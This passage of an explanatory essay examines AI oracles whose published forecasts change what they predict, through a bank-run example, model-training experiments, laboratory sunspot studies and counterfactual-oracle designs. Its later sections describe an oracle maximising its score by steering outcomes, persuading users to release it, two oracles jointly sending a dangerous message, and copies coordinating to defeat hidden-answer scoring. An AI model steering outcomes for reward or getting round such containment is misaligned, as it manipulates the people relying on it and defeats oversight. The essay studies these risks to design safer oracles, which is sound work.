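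The deluded oracle behaves roughly like a retrained newspaper. The fixed point at −2 is unstable and the one at 4 is stable, so the oracle drifts away from −2. Its random starting value falls below −2 about 30% of the time, close to the share of runs that ended at −5, the lowest answer it could give. In the other runs it settled on 4, the self-fulfilling answer with the larger loss. Its loss was lower in the early rounds of learning than after it had converged.

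The two oracles that search don't depend on a starting value and differ only in how many answers they can try. The one with 11 answers never found the cheat, while the one with 101 found it and repeated it for the rest of the run. In the bank example, a newspaper that tried every forecast from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points would keep announcing 100%, the score-maximising forecast from the previous section.

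Armstrong wrote both the reaction and the decision rules himself, and the deluded oracle is little more than a running average. The simulation shows what each rule leads to, but it gives no evidence about which rule a large neural network would learn.

### Why the training data may not settle the matter

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes argue that the usual training data can't determine which rule a network learns. Suppose developers train an oracle on decades of banking records from before anyone read its forecasts. In those records the true probability of a run was the same whatever the oracle might have announced, so the reaction function was flat. An oracle that reports its estimate and ignores its influence would do as well on the records as one that works out the effect of each answer and picks the highest-scoring one. The two would behave differently only after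 training, once depositors start reading the forecasts.

Even an oracle that ignores its own influence can end up choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. An accurate model of its world includes a newspaper that prints the forecasts of a system just like it. To predict the depositors, the oracle has to predict that system, which is predicting another copy, and so on. Rubi and Johannes expect the oracle to settle on a fixed point of this regress. They worry that nobody knows which one, though they think this could still be safer than a fixed point picked to serve some objective. The oracle might avoid the regress by replacing the copy with a fixed guess or a simpler predictor. In the bank example, if the simpler predictor always gave 55%, the oracle would announce 53.8%. That answer is unique, but it depends on whoever supplied the 55%.

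They suggest that an oracle that does take its influence into account is likely to give either the first self-fulfilling forecast it finds or, if it finds several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. In their example, announcing an 80% chance of an event would make the chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. An oracle that maximises its score would announce 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. An oracle that just reports its honest estimate would have no basis for choosing between them, so something else has to break the tie. One worrying tie-breaker they mention is the effect on the accuracy of later forecasts, but they don't see how training would produce an oracle that used it only for ties.

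There is some reason to expect a trained oracle to report its probabilities honestly. An oracle that maximises its score must estimate the probabilities and then calculate what to announce, and on the training data the second step never improves the score. If training favours simpler solutions, it should leave that step out. Rubi and Johannes treat this as a plausible guess. They also write that an oracle that ignores every kind of influence is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make it more likely. They argue about what training permits but report no experiment on what it produces.

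### Does the predictor have to recognise itself?

A system may seem unable to pursue self-fulfilling forecasts unless it understands that it is making them. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* tells a story about an imaginary prediction machine that learns by something like gradient descent. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer is the same thing as the observation it expects, so the probability of the observation given the answer must be 1, like the probability of any event given that it happens.

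John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that the machine can't take its answer as given while still working it out. He also doubted that it would recognise itself. Its picture of the world might include a machine called Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, but it would learn about that machine from observations, as a neuroscientist learns about brains. He thought it would probably need special code to treat that machine as itself.

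Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that training favours simple models. A model that predicts its own behaviour needs a description of how it makes predictions. It already contains one, so the simplest model would use the same machinery to make predictions and to predict its own behaviour. This seems to conflict with the argument that simplicity favours honest reporting, but both can be right, because a predictor could recognise itself in its model of the world and still report its honest estimate.

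Demski answered that the machine could reach self-fulfilling forecasts without looking for them. He described a person who often asks it what they will do and tends to do whatever it predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the more regular pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still, until the two reach a fixed point. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may skip ahead and announce something close to the end result.

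Maxwell then looked for ways a machine without self-awareness could still go wrong, and concluded that self-awareness was not the deciding factor. Suppose the machine believes only that some predictor exists whose forecasts always come true. It drafts a story about the future in which that predictor announces a 55% chance of a run, works out that the true chance would then be 53.8%, and revises the announcement to match. It repeats this until the announced chance and the true chance agree. The same thing happens if people keep asking the machine the same question and it accounts for their reaction to its last answer.

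In the bank example, each revision of the story, each round of retraining and each level of the regress that Rubi and Johannes describe applies the reaction function once. All three processes therefore lead from 55% to 10% and from 65% to 90%, if they run for enough steps and the machine estimates the reaction correctly. The result depends on where the process starts, not on whether the machine recognises the predictor as itself.

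These are thought experiments, but another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, identified a condition that researchers can test. He argued that training a model on data its own predictions influence should favour models that find self-fulfilling forecasts, because those forecasts come true. A model trained only on data it can't influence and then frozen probably won't behave this way.

### Selecting among many models

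In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained models in small environments where predictions changed later data. They tested whether a model would use this influence to improve its performance when its designers meant it only to predict well. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst 20% of the models with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

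In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and lowers the error later. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost always gave the accurate prediction. Models trained with population-based training often gave the false one, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent.

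A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each model plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. The researchers set the models to maximize only the current reward, so the models were meant to defect, and with ordinary training they did. But population-based training often produced models that cooperated with their future selves.

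This happened even when the copying took place after every step, so that the time horizon of selection was no longer than that of the models. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a model which cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so is receiving the benefit when selection takes place. Selection then rewards a policy for the effects it has already had, without any model planning ahead. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no selection among models. It learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs when they gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Without these, it always learned to defect.

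They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. A model that makes the future easier to predict then mostly benefits whichever model arrives next, so selection no longer favours the first. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with small populations and frequent copying the models still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

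The third environment was a simulated news service, in which showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and affected whether users of that type came back. The recommender, a small neural network, had to predict which article each user would click. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Models from population-based training caused more change than equally accurate models from ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Context swapping did not help here, perhaps because the copies of the environment diverged and each came to need a different model.

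The experiments used trained models, but very small ones, and the researchers built the influence into every environment. None of the tests offered a choice among several self-fulfilling forecasts. The tests do show that changing how developers select models can reveal an incentive that ordinary training had hidden, even if the performance measure stays the same.

In the bank example, the result of selection would depend on whose forecast the depositors read. Suppose each candidate model publishes in its own city, and the developers keep the models with the best quadratic scores. A model that announces 100% then beats those that announce 10% or 90%, even though no model has calculated its own influence. Now suppose instead that depositors everywhere read one published forecast, and the developers score every candidate on whether runs follow. If the published forecast is 10%, a candidate that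 also gives 10% averages 0.82, and one that gives 90% averages −0.46. If the published forecast is 90%, the scores are reversed. Selection then keeps whichever of the two forecasts was already published.

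## How far can a published forecast move real outcomes?

The bank's reaction function is invented, so it isn't evidence of how real readers behave. We need evidence from real readers on whether a published forecast influences the outcome at all, and separate evidence on whether it can select among several self-sustaining outcomes.

Most direct evidence of selection comes from laboratories, where researchers set up a situation with two self-sustaining outcomes and announce one at random.

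### Random announcements in the laboratory

Economists call a public signal with no bearing on the underlying situation a "sunspot". A sunspot can change what people do only by changing what they expect of each other.

*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence that such signals can select an outcome. Five buyers and five sellers traded in a market with two possible equilibrium prices. Some traders did better at one price and some at the other. A public announcement forecast which price would prevail. In a closed-book call market, where traders submit orders without seeing anyone else's, the announcement always determined the price. In a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers arrive, it did so only occasionally, probably because the bids and offers gave traders better evidence of what others would do. The effect also required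 everyone to understand the announcement in the same way.

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, tested a bank run. Ten depositors each had one unit in an experimental bank and decided simultaneously whether to withdraw or wait. The bank promised an amount r to anyone who withdrew, and whatever remained doubled and went to those who waited. If e of the N depositors withdrew, the payoffs were

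withdraw: min(r, N/e)

wait: max(0, 2(N − er)/(N − e)).

When r = 1.54, each depositor gets 2 if everyone waits and 1 if everyone withdraws. If three withdraw, both choices pay about 1.54. If seven withdraw, the bank runs out of money and those who waited get nothing. A depositor therefore does best to do what most others do, so "everyone waits" and "everyone withdraws" are both self-sustaining.

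In each round at this setting, the screen showed a forecast that three or more people would choose to withdraw, or that three or fewer would. The instructions explained that a random process generated the forecasts, that they "can be right or wrong", and that the experimenter knew no better than the participants. In the six practice rounds before the 50 paid ones, the researchers fixed the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true, which gave participants some reason to take the forecasts seriously.

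Arifovic and Jiang varied r to change the share of depositors who had to wait to make waiting pay better than withdrawing. They ran six groups at each of three values of r.

| Share who must wait | Choices matching a forecast of few withdrawals | Choices matching a forecast of many | Where the groups ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 3% | All six waited |
| 70%, four groups | 79–96% | 78–85% | Switched with the forecast throughout |
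| 70%, two groups | 29–40% | 85–88% | Followed at first, then ran |
| 90% | 19% | 89% | All six ran |

At the middle setting, the random forecast decided the outcome in four of the six groups. On average, about 0.4 to 2.1 people withdrew after a reassuring forecast and about 7.8 to 8.5 after an alarming one. Theory also allows both outcomes at the other two settings, but there depositors hardly responded to the forecast. When only 20% had to wait, waiting was so safe that a forecast of mass withdrawals did not come true. When 90% had to wait, about eight people withdrew whatever the forecast.

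The two groups that stopped following the forecast show how a forecast can lose its influence. Withdrawals fell during two early spells of reassuring forecasts, but not enough to make the forecasts accurate. Participants later stopped responding to the forecasts and kept withdrawing.

Arifovic and Jiang conclude that announcements matter most when people are unsure what others will do, and they advise officials to choose their words carefully in a crisis. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna found similarly mixed results in an experimental economy with a good and a bad steady state, where some groups followed irrelevant announcements and others settled on one of the two states.

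### Ten people or eighty

A forecast in a newspaper reaches far more than ten people. In *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to run the same bank game with 1,246 participants, in 18 groups of ten and 12 groups of 78 to 90. At the end, two of the small groups were still following the announcements, and none of the large groups were.

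Whether the large groups ended in a bank run depended on the payoffs. When r was 1.54, all eight groups ran on the bank. When r was 1.33, which made waiting the better choice if more than half waited, all four groups waited. One of the eight groups that ran had mostly followed the first three forecasts, but when a reassuring forecast returned in period 39, too few people switched back to waiting.

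The forecasts probably influenced the large groups' first moves. With r at 1.54, 64% of participants withdrew in the first paid round when the forecast predicted many withdrawals, compared with 31% when it predicted few. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions also differed in how often the forecast changed. But all eight groups ended at the same outcome, so the forecasts seem to have affected early choices without determining which outcome the groups reached.

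Reassurance may also have failed partly because 31% still withdrew at first. Withdrawing pays better than waiting once more than 30% withdraw, so even the groups that saw a reassuring forecast started at the tipping point. In the groups of ten that saw the same forecast, 23% withdrew at first, and four of the six groups ended up waiting. The gap between 31% and 23% could be chance.

Arifovic and colleagues suggest two reasons why group size matters. The first is that people may find it harder to trust a large crowd to stay calm. In the questionnaire, 16% to 22% of participants in large groups at the risky setting said they had started by withdrawing because it was safer, while hardly anyone in the small groups said this. The second is that a single depositor can tip a group of ten back towards waiting but has almost no effect on a group of eighty. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

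Even in small groups, published forecasts did not reliably steer the outcome. One version repeated Arifovic and Jiang's middle setting, with ten people, the same payoffs and forecasts that changed just as rarely. None of its six groups followed the forecasts to the end, compared with four of six in the earlier study. The two groups that did follow them were in another version, where the forecasts changed at random from round to round.

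These experiments are a hard test for announcements because participants knew that the forecasts were random. Readers of a real forecast usually believe that the forecaster knows something about the bank, so they should respond more strongly. But real banks have thousands of depositors, and the large groups in the experiments ran at the risky setting even when the forecast was reassuring. A trusted newspaper may therefore find it easier to start a run among many nervous depositors than to prevent one.

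### When the forecast sets the price of a loan

Credit ratings have a more direct effect on the outcomes they forecast. A rating agency predicts how likely a borrower is to default, and some loan contracts raise the interest rate when the rating falls. Under those contracts, a downgrade increases the borrower's costs and makes default more likely.

Gustavo Manso (2013) modelled this loop in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*. In his model, a firm's cash flow varies at random, and its owners default when keeping the firm alive is no longer worth the cost. A lower rating raises the firm's interest payments, which makes the owners default sooner. The agency wants its ratings to match the true risk of default, but that risk depends on the ratings themselves.

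More than one rating policy can then be accurate. Lenient ratings keep interest low, so owners hold on longer and few firms default, which makes the ratings accurate. Strict ratings have the opposite effects, so they can be accurate too. As an invented example, suppose a firm would pay 5% interest and have a 2% chance of default with a good rating, but pay 9% and have a 10% chance with a poor one. If the agency defines a good rating as a 2% risk and a poor one as a 10% risk, either rating would be correct. The agency's steering power over this firm is the difference between the two default risks, 8 percentage points.

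Manso advises rating agencies to consider how their ratings affect the borrower's survival as well as whether the ratings are accurate. Among accurate policies, he favours the lenient one because it leads to fewer defaults. In his model a lenient rating can therefore be accurate, which complicates the common complaint that agencies are too kind to borrowers. This doesn't justify a rating that would still be wrong after its effect on interest costs.

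He also finds that after a small piece of bad news, an accurate agency may have to cut a firm's rating by several notches, or the firm may default at once. As with the bank's upper fixed points, a small change in conditions can mean that a forecast that would have come true no longer would.

Competition can make this worse. In Manso's model, adding agencies can lead to downgrades, more defaults and lower welfare. Suppose a loan's interest rate depends on the lowest rating. If one agency becomes strict, the firm pays more interest and becomes riskier, so a lenient rival has to downgrade it too to stay accurate.

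The model shows how the choice can arise for a rating agency. It doesn't show how many real borrowers could sustain two different ratings.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction can change an outcome even if only one person reads it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. One predicts that a discharged patient will probably return, so staff arrange extra care, which may prevent the return. The other predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

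*When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows mathematically how a model can harm patients and still pass an accuracy check. Suppose doctors use a tumour's growth rate to predict how long a patient will live, and give radiotherapy only to those with a good prognosis. If fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, the patients who lose treatment are those who would have gained most from it. They die sooner, as predicted, so the model still distinguishes patients who live longer from those who die sooner, perhaps better than before.

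The accuracy in this result is discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is a stricter test, which requires that 30% of patients given a 30% risk die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for their decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. In the terms of the bank example, the forecast equals the baseline and still comes true after people read it. A hospital that looks only for models whose calibration never changes would therefore select models that don't change outcomes.

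Their argument concerns influence and doesn't need several self-fulfilling forecasts, but a strict treatment cutoff can create them. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of death with treatment and an 80% risk without it, and doctors withhold treatment whenever the predicted risk is 50% or more. Predictions of 30% and 80% would both come true, because the first leads to treatment and the second doesn't. The model's steering power over this patient is 50 points. This doesn't require a crowd, because the doctors' cutoff alone makes the reaction steep enough.

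### How to detect influence

Outcomes that follow ordinary forecasts are poor evidence that the forecasts influenced them. Patients with alarming forecasts usually die more often than others, but they were probably sicker already. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose tossing a fair coin to assign each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" before training a model, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. A large enough difference must come from the predictions, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

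They also estimate how many cases this takes. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases to reach the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 25% and 65%, that is about 12 cases per group, and for rates of 10% and 12%, it is about 1,880. These numbers are lower limits for planning, because at this size an average result only just reaches significance and a real test would miss the effect about half the time. In simulations with nearly equal rates, even 10,000 cases per group were not enough.

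The test can't distinguish influence from selection. A forecaster might announce a 10% chance of a run for a random half of a set of banks and 90% for the other half. If the banks have the reaction f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, runs occur at 25% and 65% of them. The test easily detects the influence, but neither forecast comes true, and the forecaster has no steering power. If the banks were like the three-forecast bank, the rates would be 10% and 90%, as announced. A researcher looking for selection therefore has to compare each group's rate with its own forecast as well as with the other group's rate. This takes more data, since measuring a 10% rate to within 5 points requires about 140 similar banks.

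Gower-Winter and Krempl simplify the test by assuming that predictions affect all cases in the same way. If an alarming forecast made depositors flee some banks and led other banks to raise more capital, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect neither. They also acknowledge that random predictions may be too costly or ethically doubtful in areas such as healthcare. For example, doctors might treat patients based on a random prognosis.

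### What makes steering power large or small

Steering power depends first on how many people read the forecast and believe it, as the bank example showed. In the laboratory, participants stopped trusting forecasts that didn't come true, so a forecaster may lose steering power by being wrong early.

A forecast's effect also depends on how closely each person's best action is tied to what others do. Bank depositors and traders in a call market have to guess what others will do, and a public forecast gives them all the same guess. Information about what others are actually doing can replace that guess, as in Duffy and Fisher's double auction. But even when people's best actions depend on what others do, a forecast may not select the outcome, as happened in the large groups.

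Finally, the facts may allow only one outcome. Arifovic and Jiang cite a 2003 study by Calomiris and Mason of bank failures in the Great Depression. Facts such as each bank's condition and the state of the economy explained the risk of failure well in three banking crises. In a fourth, in early 1933, there was a large increase in failures that these facts didn't explain. Panic could explain the increase, but so could facts that the study didn't measure.

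In June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether the American bank IndyMac could survive. Depositors panicked, which critics blamed on the letter, and regulators seized the bank about two weeks after the letter's release. But IndyMac was already losing heavily on mortgages. The letter may have made the difference between survival and failure, or it may only have hastened a failure that was coming anyway.

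Influence is easier to find in the field. Arifovic and Jiang cite Gade and colleagues (2013), who studied politicians' statements about Greek, Irish and Portuguese debt from 2009 to 2011. Borrowing costs relative to Germany's tended to be lower when the statements contained more positive words and higher when they contained more negative ones. This suggests that the statements moved markets, but not that there were two self-sustaining levels of borrowing costs.

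### AI forecasts

AI forecasts are becoming accurate enough that people have good reason to trust them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which language models and people forecast the same unresolved questions. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend held, the best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters.

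Systems built specifically for forecasting may have matched superforecasters earlier. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that its system did so on ForecastBench. On harder questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than the price alone.

It is less clear how many people act on such forecasts. A fund that trades on a private forecast influences prices only through its own trades. Lenders and hospitals already use predictive models, but each prediction usually concerns one borrower or patient, so any steering happens one case at a time. The closest parallel to the newspaper would be many depositors asking the same few AI systems whether their bank is safe. If the answers were similar and most depositors acted on them, those systems would have the newspaper's steering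 power even though nobody published a forecast.

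## What if the forecaster is scored only when nobody reads the forecast?

A newspaper's forecast can change the chance of a bank run only if somebody reads it. A payer could therefore keep some forecasts secret, wait to see whether those banks suffer runs, and score the newspaper on those forecasts alone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this method, called counterfactual scoring, for AI systems far more capable than the people who consult them.

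They deliberately assumed the worst about such an oracle, which was that every question had at least one possible answer that would trick or persuade its users into releasing it, and that it would then collect the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward would always give that answer. Its owners could remove the incentive to manipulate users by switching it off before anyone read the answer, but then it would have no incentive to answer well either.

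### Scoring only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design keeps the incentive to answer well. It works as follows.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit or whether a bank suffers a run.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random event E, with a small probability, decides whether people will see the answer.
4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
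5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, takes the value of F from a source fixed in advance, and pays the oracle according to how close it came.

Dai (2019) restated this in machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Hiding an answer amounts to choosing that question as a training example, so the system learns from a random sample of the questions it faces and keeps learning as conditions change. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the same sampling in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where people label a small random share of cases, chosen only after the system has answered.

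The order matters because a system that knew which answers people would read could answer the hidden ones accurately and use the others to steer. Christiano argues that if the system can't predict the draw, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well in training should behave well on the other cases too.

### Why only one answer is best

The oracle's reward is

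R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a strictly proper scoring rule. If E has probability ε, the expected reward for answering o is ε times the expected score when the answer stays hidden. In that case nobody has read o, so it can't have affected F:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o.

For a bank run, the right-hand side is the baseline, b. With the quadratic score, the expected reward is

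ε × [1 − 2(o − b)² − 2b(1 − b)].

When depositors read the forecast, the newspaper could gain by making the outcome more predictable, which lowered the last term. Here that term is constant, so the newspaper can improve its score only by reducing the gap between o and b, and its single best answer is o = b. The same argument works for any strictly proper rule.

Hiding the forecast also stops a payer from steering the newspaper by adding a bonus of 0.01 whenever a run happens. With a baseline of 30%, that bonus averages 0.003 whatever the newspaper forecasts, so it no longer favours 90% over 10%. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on the same fact. One of their rules differs from the ordinary squared error only by an added F², which they can ignore because the oracle has no influence over it. For a bank run, F is 1 or 0, so F² is a bonus for runs, and it is harmless only while the forecast stays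 hidden.

The choice of scoring rule matters again if the oracle may choose what to forecast. Suppose the newspaper asks which of several banks is most likely to suffer a run, and how likely that is. An accurate forecast of probability q scores g(q) on average, where g is the bowl-shaped curve from which Armstrong and O'Rourke build the rule. They require g to rise with q, so that the oracle names the likeliest event. The quadratic score used above doesn't meet this requirement. It gives an average score of 0.58 for an accurate forecast of 30% and 0.905 for one of 5%, so the oracle would name the safer bank.

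The draw must also be independent of the banks' condition. If editors hid forecasts mostly in quiet weeks, the oracle would learn how often banks suffer runs in quiet weeks.

### The bank run with hidden forecasts

Suppose 30% of banks like this one suffer a run when no forecast appears. The system forecasts 30%, and once depositors have read that, the true probability is 24.6%. If the baseline is 70%, the system forecasts 70% and the true probability becomes 71.8%.

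Neither forecast is self-fulfilling, and the 30% forecast has the largest error of any forecast between the two stable ones. But the system had no choice to make, because it could not have scored higher by saying 10% or 90%, and the 80 points of steering power are gone. Publishing the forecast still prevents about five runs in every hundred such banks. The baseline and the depositors determine the size and direction of this effect, and the system gains nothing from it.

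Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies. When the forecast is hidden, the companies earn profits of 25, 24, and so on down to 0. When investors and customers see it, each company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. If the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and the forecast is published, the company earns 7.8. They trained a small neural network on the hidden cases only. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the published ones, because it was predicting what each company would earn with the forecast hidden.

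The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about steering. Each company has only one self-fulfilling forecast, which is 1.75 times its hidden-case profit. For the company above, a forecast of 10.5 would produce a profit of 10.5. The network therefore never had several correct answers to choose from, and it was also too simple to look for manipulative ones.

### What hiding costs

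A hidden forecast helps nobody, so owners will want to hide few of them, and the system will learn slowly as a result. Measuring a baseline of 30% to within 5 points takes about 320 hidden cases. The newspaper would need to make about 32,000 forecasts to collect that many if it hides 1% of them, or about 3,200 if it hides 10%.

Several things reduce how often forecasts must be hidden. The oracle can answer many questions at once, and its reward is then the sum of the scores if E hides them all. A newspaper that rates a hundred banks in each edition would need to hide only three or four editions, although panics spread, so a hundred banks in one week provide less information than a hundred separate cases. A proper scoring rule needs only one outcome per forecast, so different banks can all contribute. Records from before the newspaper began forecasting can supply a starting estimate, which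 hidden cases then only have to keep up to date. Dai warns that a system may perform very badly while it adjusts to a change, which for a bank forecaster would probably mean the beginning of a crisis.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the system computes its answer inside a model of the world where nobody reads it. People then read every answer, so no forecasts are lost to hiding. But the modelled world never happens, so no outcome can show that the system is wrong about what happens when nobody reads the forecast. Actually hiding some forecasts makes that check possible.

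### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, shows people every answer. For safety, it restricts the oracle to a list of answers chosen so that none could lead to its release. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle must also receive its full reward for each answer before the next question. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

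They had a similar worry about using several oracles. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but specifying one of the 1,024 possible answers to a question takes 10 bits. The designers could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

Because people read the answer, self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, for which the best answer on the list is the same whether or not the oracle answers. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

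The bank run is one such question. Suppose the list contains only 0% and 100%, and the baseline is 30%. If the oracle stays silent, 0% is the better description and would score 0.40, while 100% would score −0.40. If depositors read the answer, 0% scores 0.838 and 100% scores 0.892, so the oracle announces that a run is certain. Even a list this short doesn't help, because one bit is enough to choose between a calm bank and a panic.

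The contents of the list matter more than its length. If the permitted answers are 10%, 20% and 30%, the oracle gives 10%, and none of the three could push the chance of a run above 24.6%. But whoever wrote that list has ruled out the panic, and someone else could rule out the calm by permitting only 80%, 90% and 100%. The design limits what the oracle can choose and leaves the rest of the choice to the person who writes the list.

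### An answer about another world

Heitzig objects that a hidden-case answer "describes the wrong world". It assumes that nobody learns the answer, which is false once someone reads it, and the people who asked knew they would read it. Armstrong (2019) had already conceded much of this in *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. He wrote that the answer might not mean anything real to the people who read it, because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

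How serious this is depends on who is using the forecast. A regulator deciding whether to step in wants to know what will happen if nobody does, and 30% is the right number for that, even if publishing it lowers the risk. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that people who ask an oracle to identify risks want self-defeating predictions. A depositor deciding whether to queue needs the chance given that everyone else has read the forecast too, which is 24.6%, but nobody has published that number.

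Publishing 24.6% instead would make the true chance 19.5%. Repeating the correction leads to 10%, the nearest stable forecast below. Starting from a baseline of 70%, it leads to 90%. A newspaper that follows this rule ends up with a self-fulfilling forecast but can't choose which one, because the baseline determines it.

When people react more sharply to forecasts, a forecast that would be right if nobody read it can be badly wrong once it is published. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the announced chance of a jam is 50% or more. If the chance would be 70% without a forecast, the service announces 70%, the drivers stay away, and the chance drops to 10%. Drivers would soon notice, and a forecaster known to be wrong loses its readers, as happened with some of the random forecasts in the laboratory.

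However, the hidden-case answer is much easier to learn. To forecast what will happen after publication, the forecaster must estimate how depositors would react to every figure the newspaper might print, but it sees only their reaction to the one the newspaper prints. Heitzig lists this as an open problem for his proposal, in which the oracle answers with a set of probabilities. That proposal starts from the baseline, so it also requires knowing what happens when the oracle gives no answer.

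### Guesses, rival forecasts and copies

The uniqueness argument requires that the hidden answer have no effect on the outcome. The answer itself has none, but people may still act on what they think it was. If the newspaper printed 60% for this bank last month, depositors who find no figure today may assume it is 60% again.

Suppose that on hidden days everyone correctly guesses the unpublished forecast and acts on it. The chance of a run when the newspaper would have printed o is then f(o), so the accurate forecasts are again 10%, 60% and 90%. If depositors instead act on the last published figure, each hidden case shows how people reacted to the system's previous forecast. Training on hidden cases then works like ordinary retraining and ends near 10% or 90%, depending on where it started.

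The choice disappears again if a few depositors don't guess. With the bank's reaction function and a baseline of 30%, only one answer remains once about 5% of the weight rests on depositors who act as if no newspaper existed. That answer is about 12%, not 30%, because everyone else's guesses make the hidden case calmer. Guessing can therefore change the baseline a great deal even when it leaves the forecaster no choice. A steeper reaction would allow more than one answer even if many more people didn't guess.

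Other forecasters can have the same effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when an oracle's answer is hidden, its owners must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would take this into account and predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

Suppose two newspapers use identical systems, each hides a random 1% of its forecasts independently of the other, and depositors react the same way to whichever forecast they see. When one newspaper's forecast is hidden, its rival's is in print 99 times out of 100, so the outcome on which the first is scored depends almost entirely on the rival's figure. With a baseline of 30%, the two can settle together on about 10%, 61% or 88%. This restores almost all of the choice among forecasts that the design was meant to remove, even though each newspaper follows it exactly. If a single draw hid both forecasts, both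 newspapers would forecast 30%, but the competing newspapers would have to share a random number and withhold their forecasts at the same time.

Forecasts also overlap in time. cousin_it, a commenter on *Contest*, pointed out that even when a long-range oracle's forecast is hidden, later oracles can publish answers that affect the outcome before it is known. Messages from a harmful AI system decades in the future could then reach the present through a chain of such oracles. cousin_it's remedy, worked out with Armstrong, is to stop using oracles for N days whenever an N-day forecast is hidden, with a kind of insurance to cover the lost service. A newspaper that makes one 30-day forecast a day and hides 1% of them would have to go without oracles on more than a fifth of all days.

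Hubinger's contest entry shows how the number of answers that must be hidden can grow. When the oracle's answer was hidden, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle would be rewarded for predicting the person's answer. Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the person easier to predict. Hubinger replied that the owners could reward the oracle only when all the smaller answers were hidden too, but acknowledged that this would hardly ever happen. With ten smaller questions, each hidden 1% of the time, it happens once in 10²⁰ cases. Dai added that people would then have to do all the work themselves, so the oracle would have nothing useful to predict.

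Separate systems could also coordinate without exchanging messages, if each reasons that its copies will decide as it does. Hubinger raised this possibility for one oracle used repeatedly. Suppose both newspapers always announce 100%. Whenever one is hidden, the other's forecast makes a run 94.6% likely, and the hidden one scores 0.892. If both announced 10% instead, they would score about 0.82. Each newspaper's exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable on the days when the other is scored.

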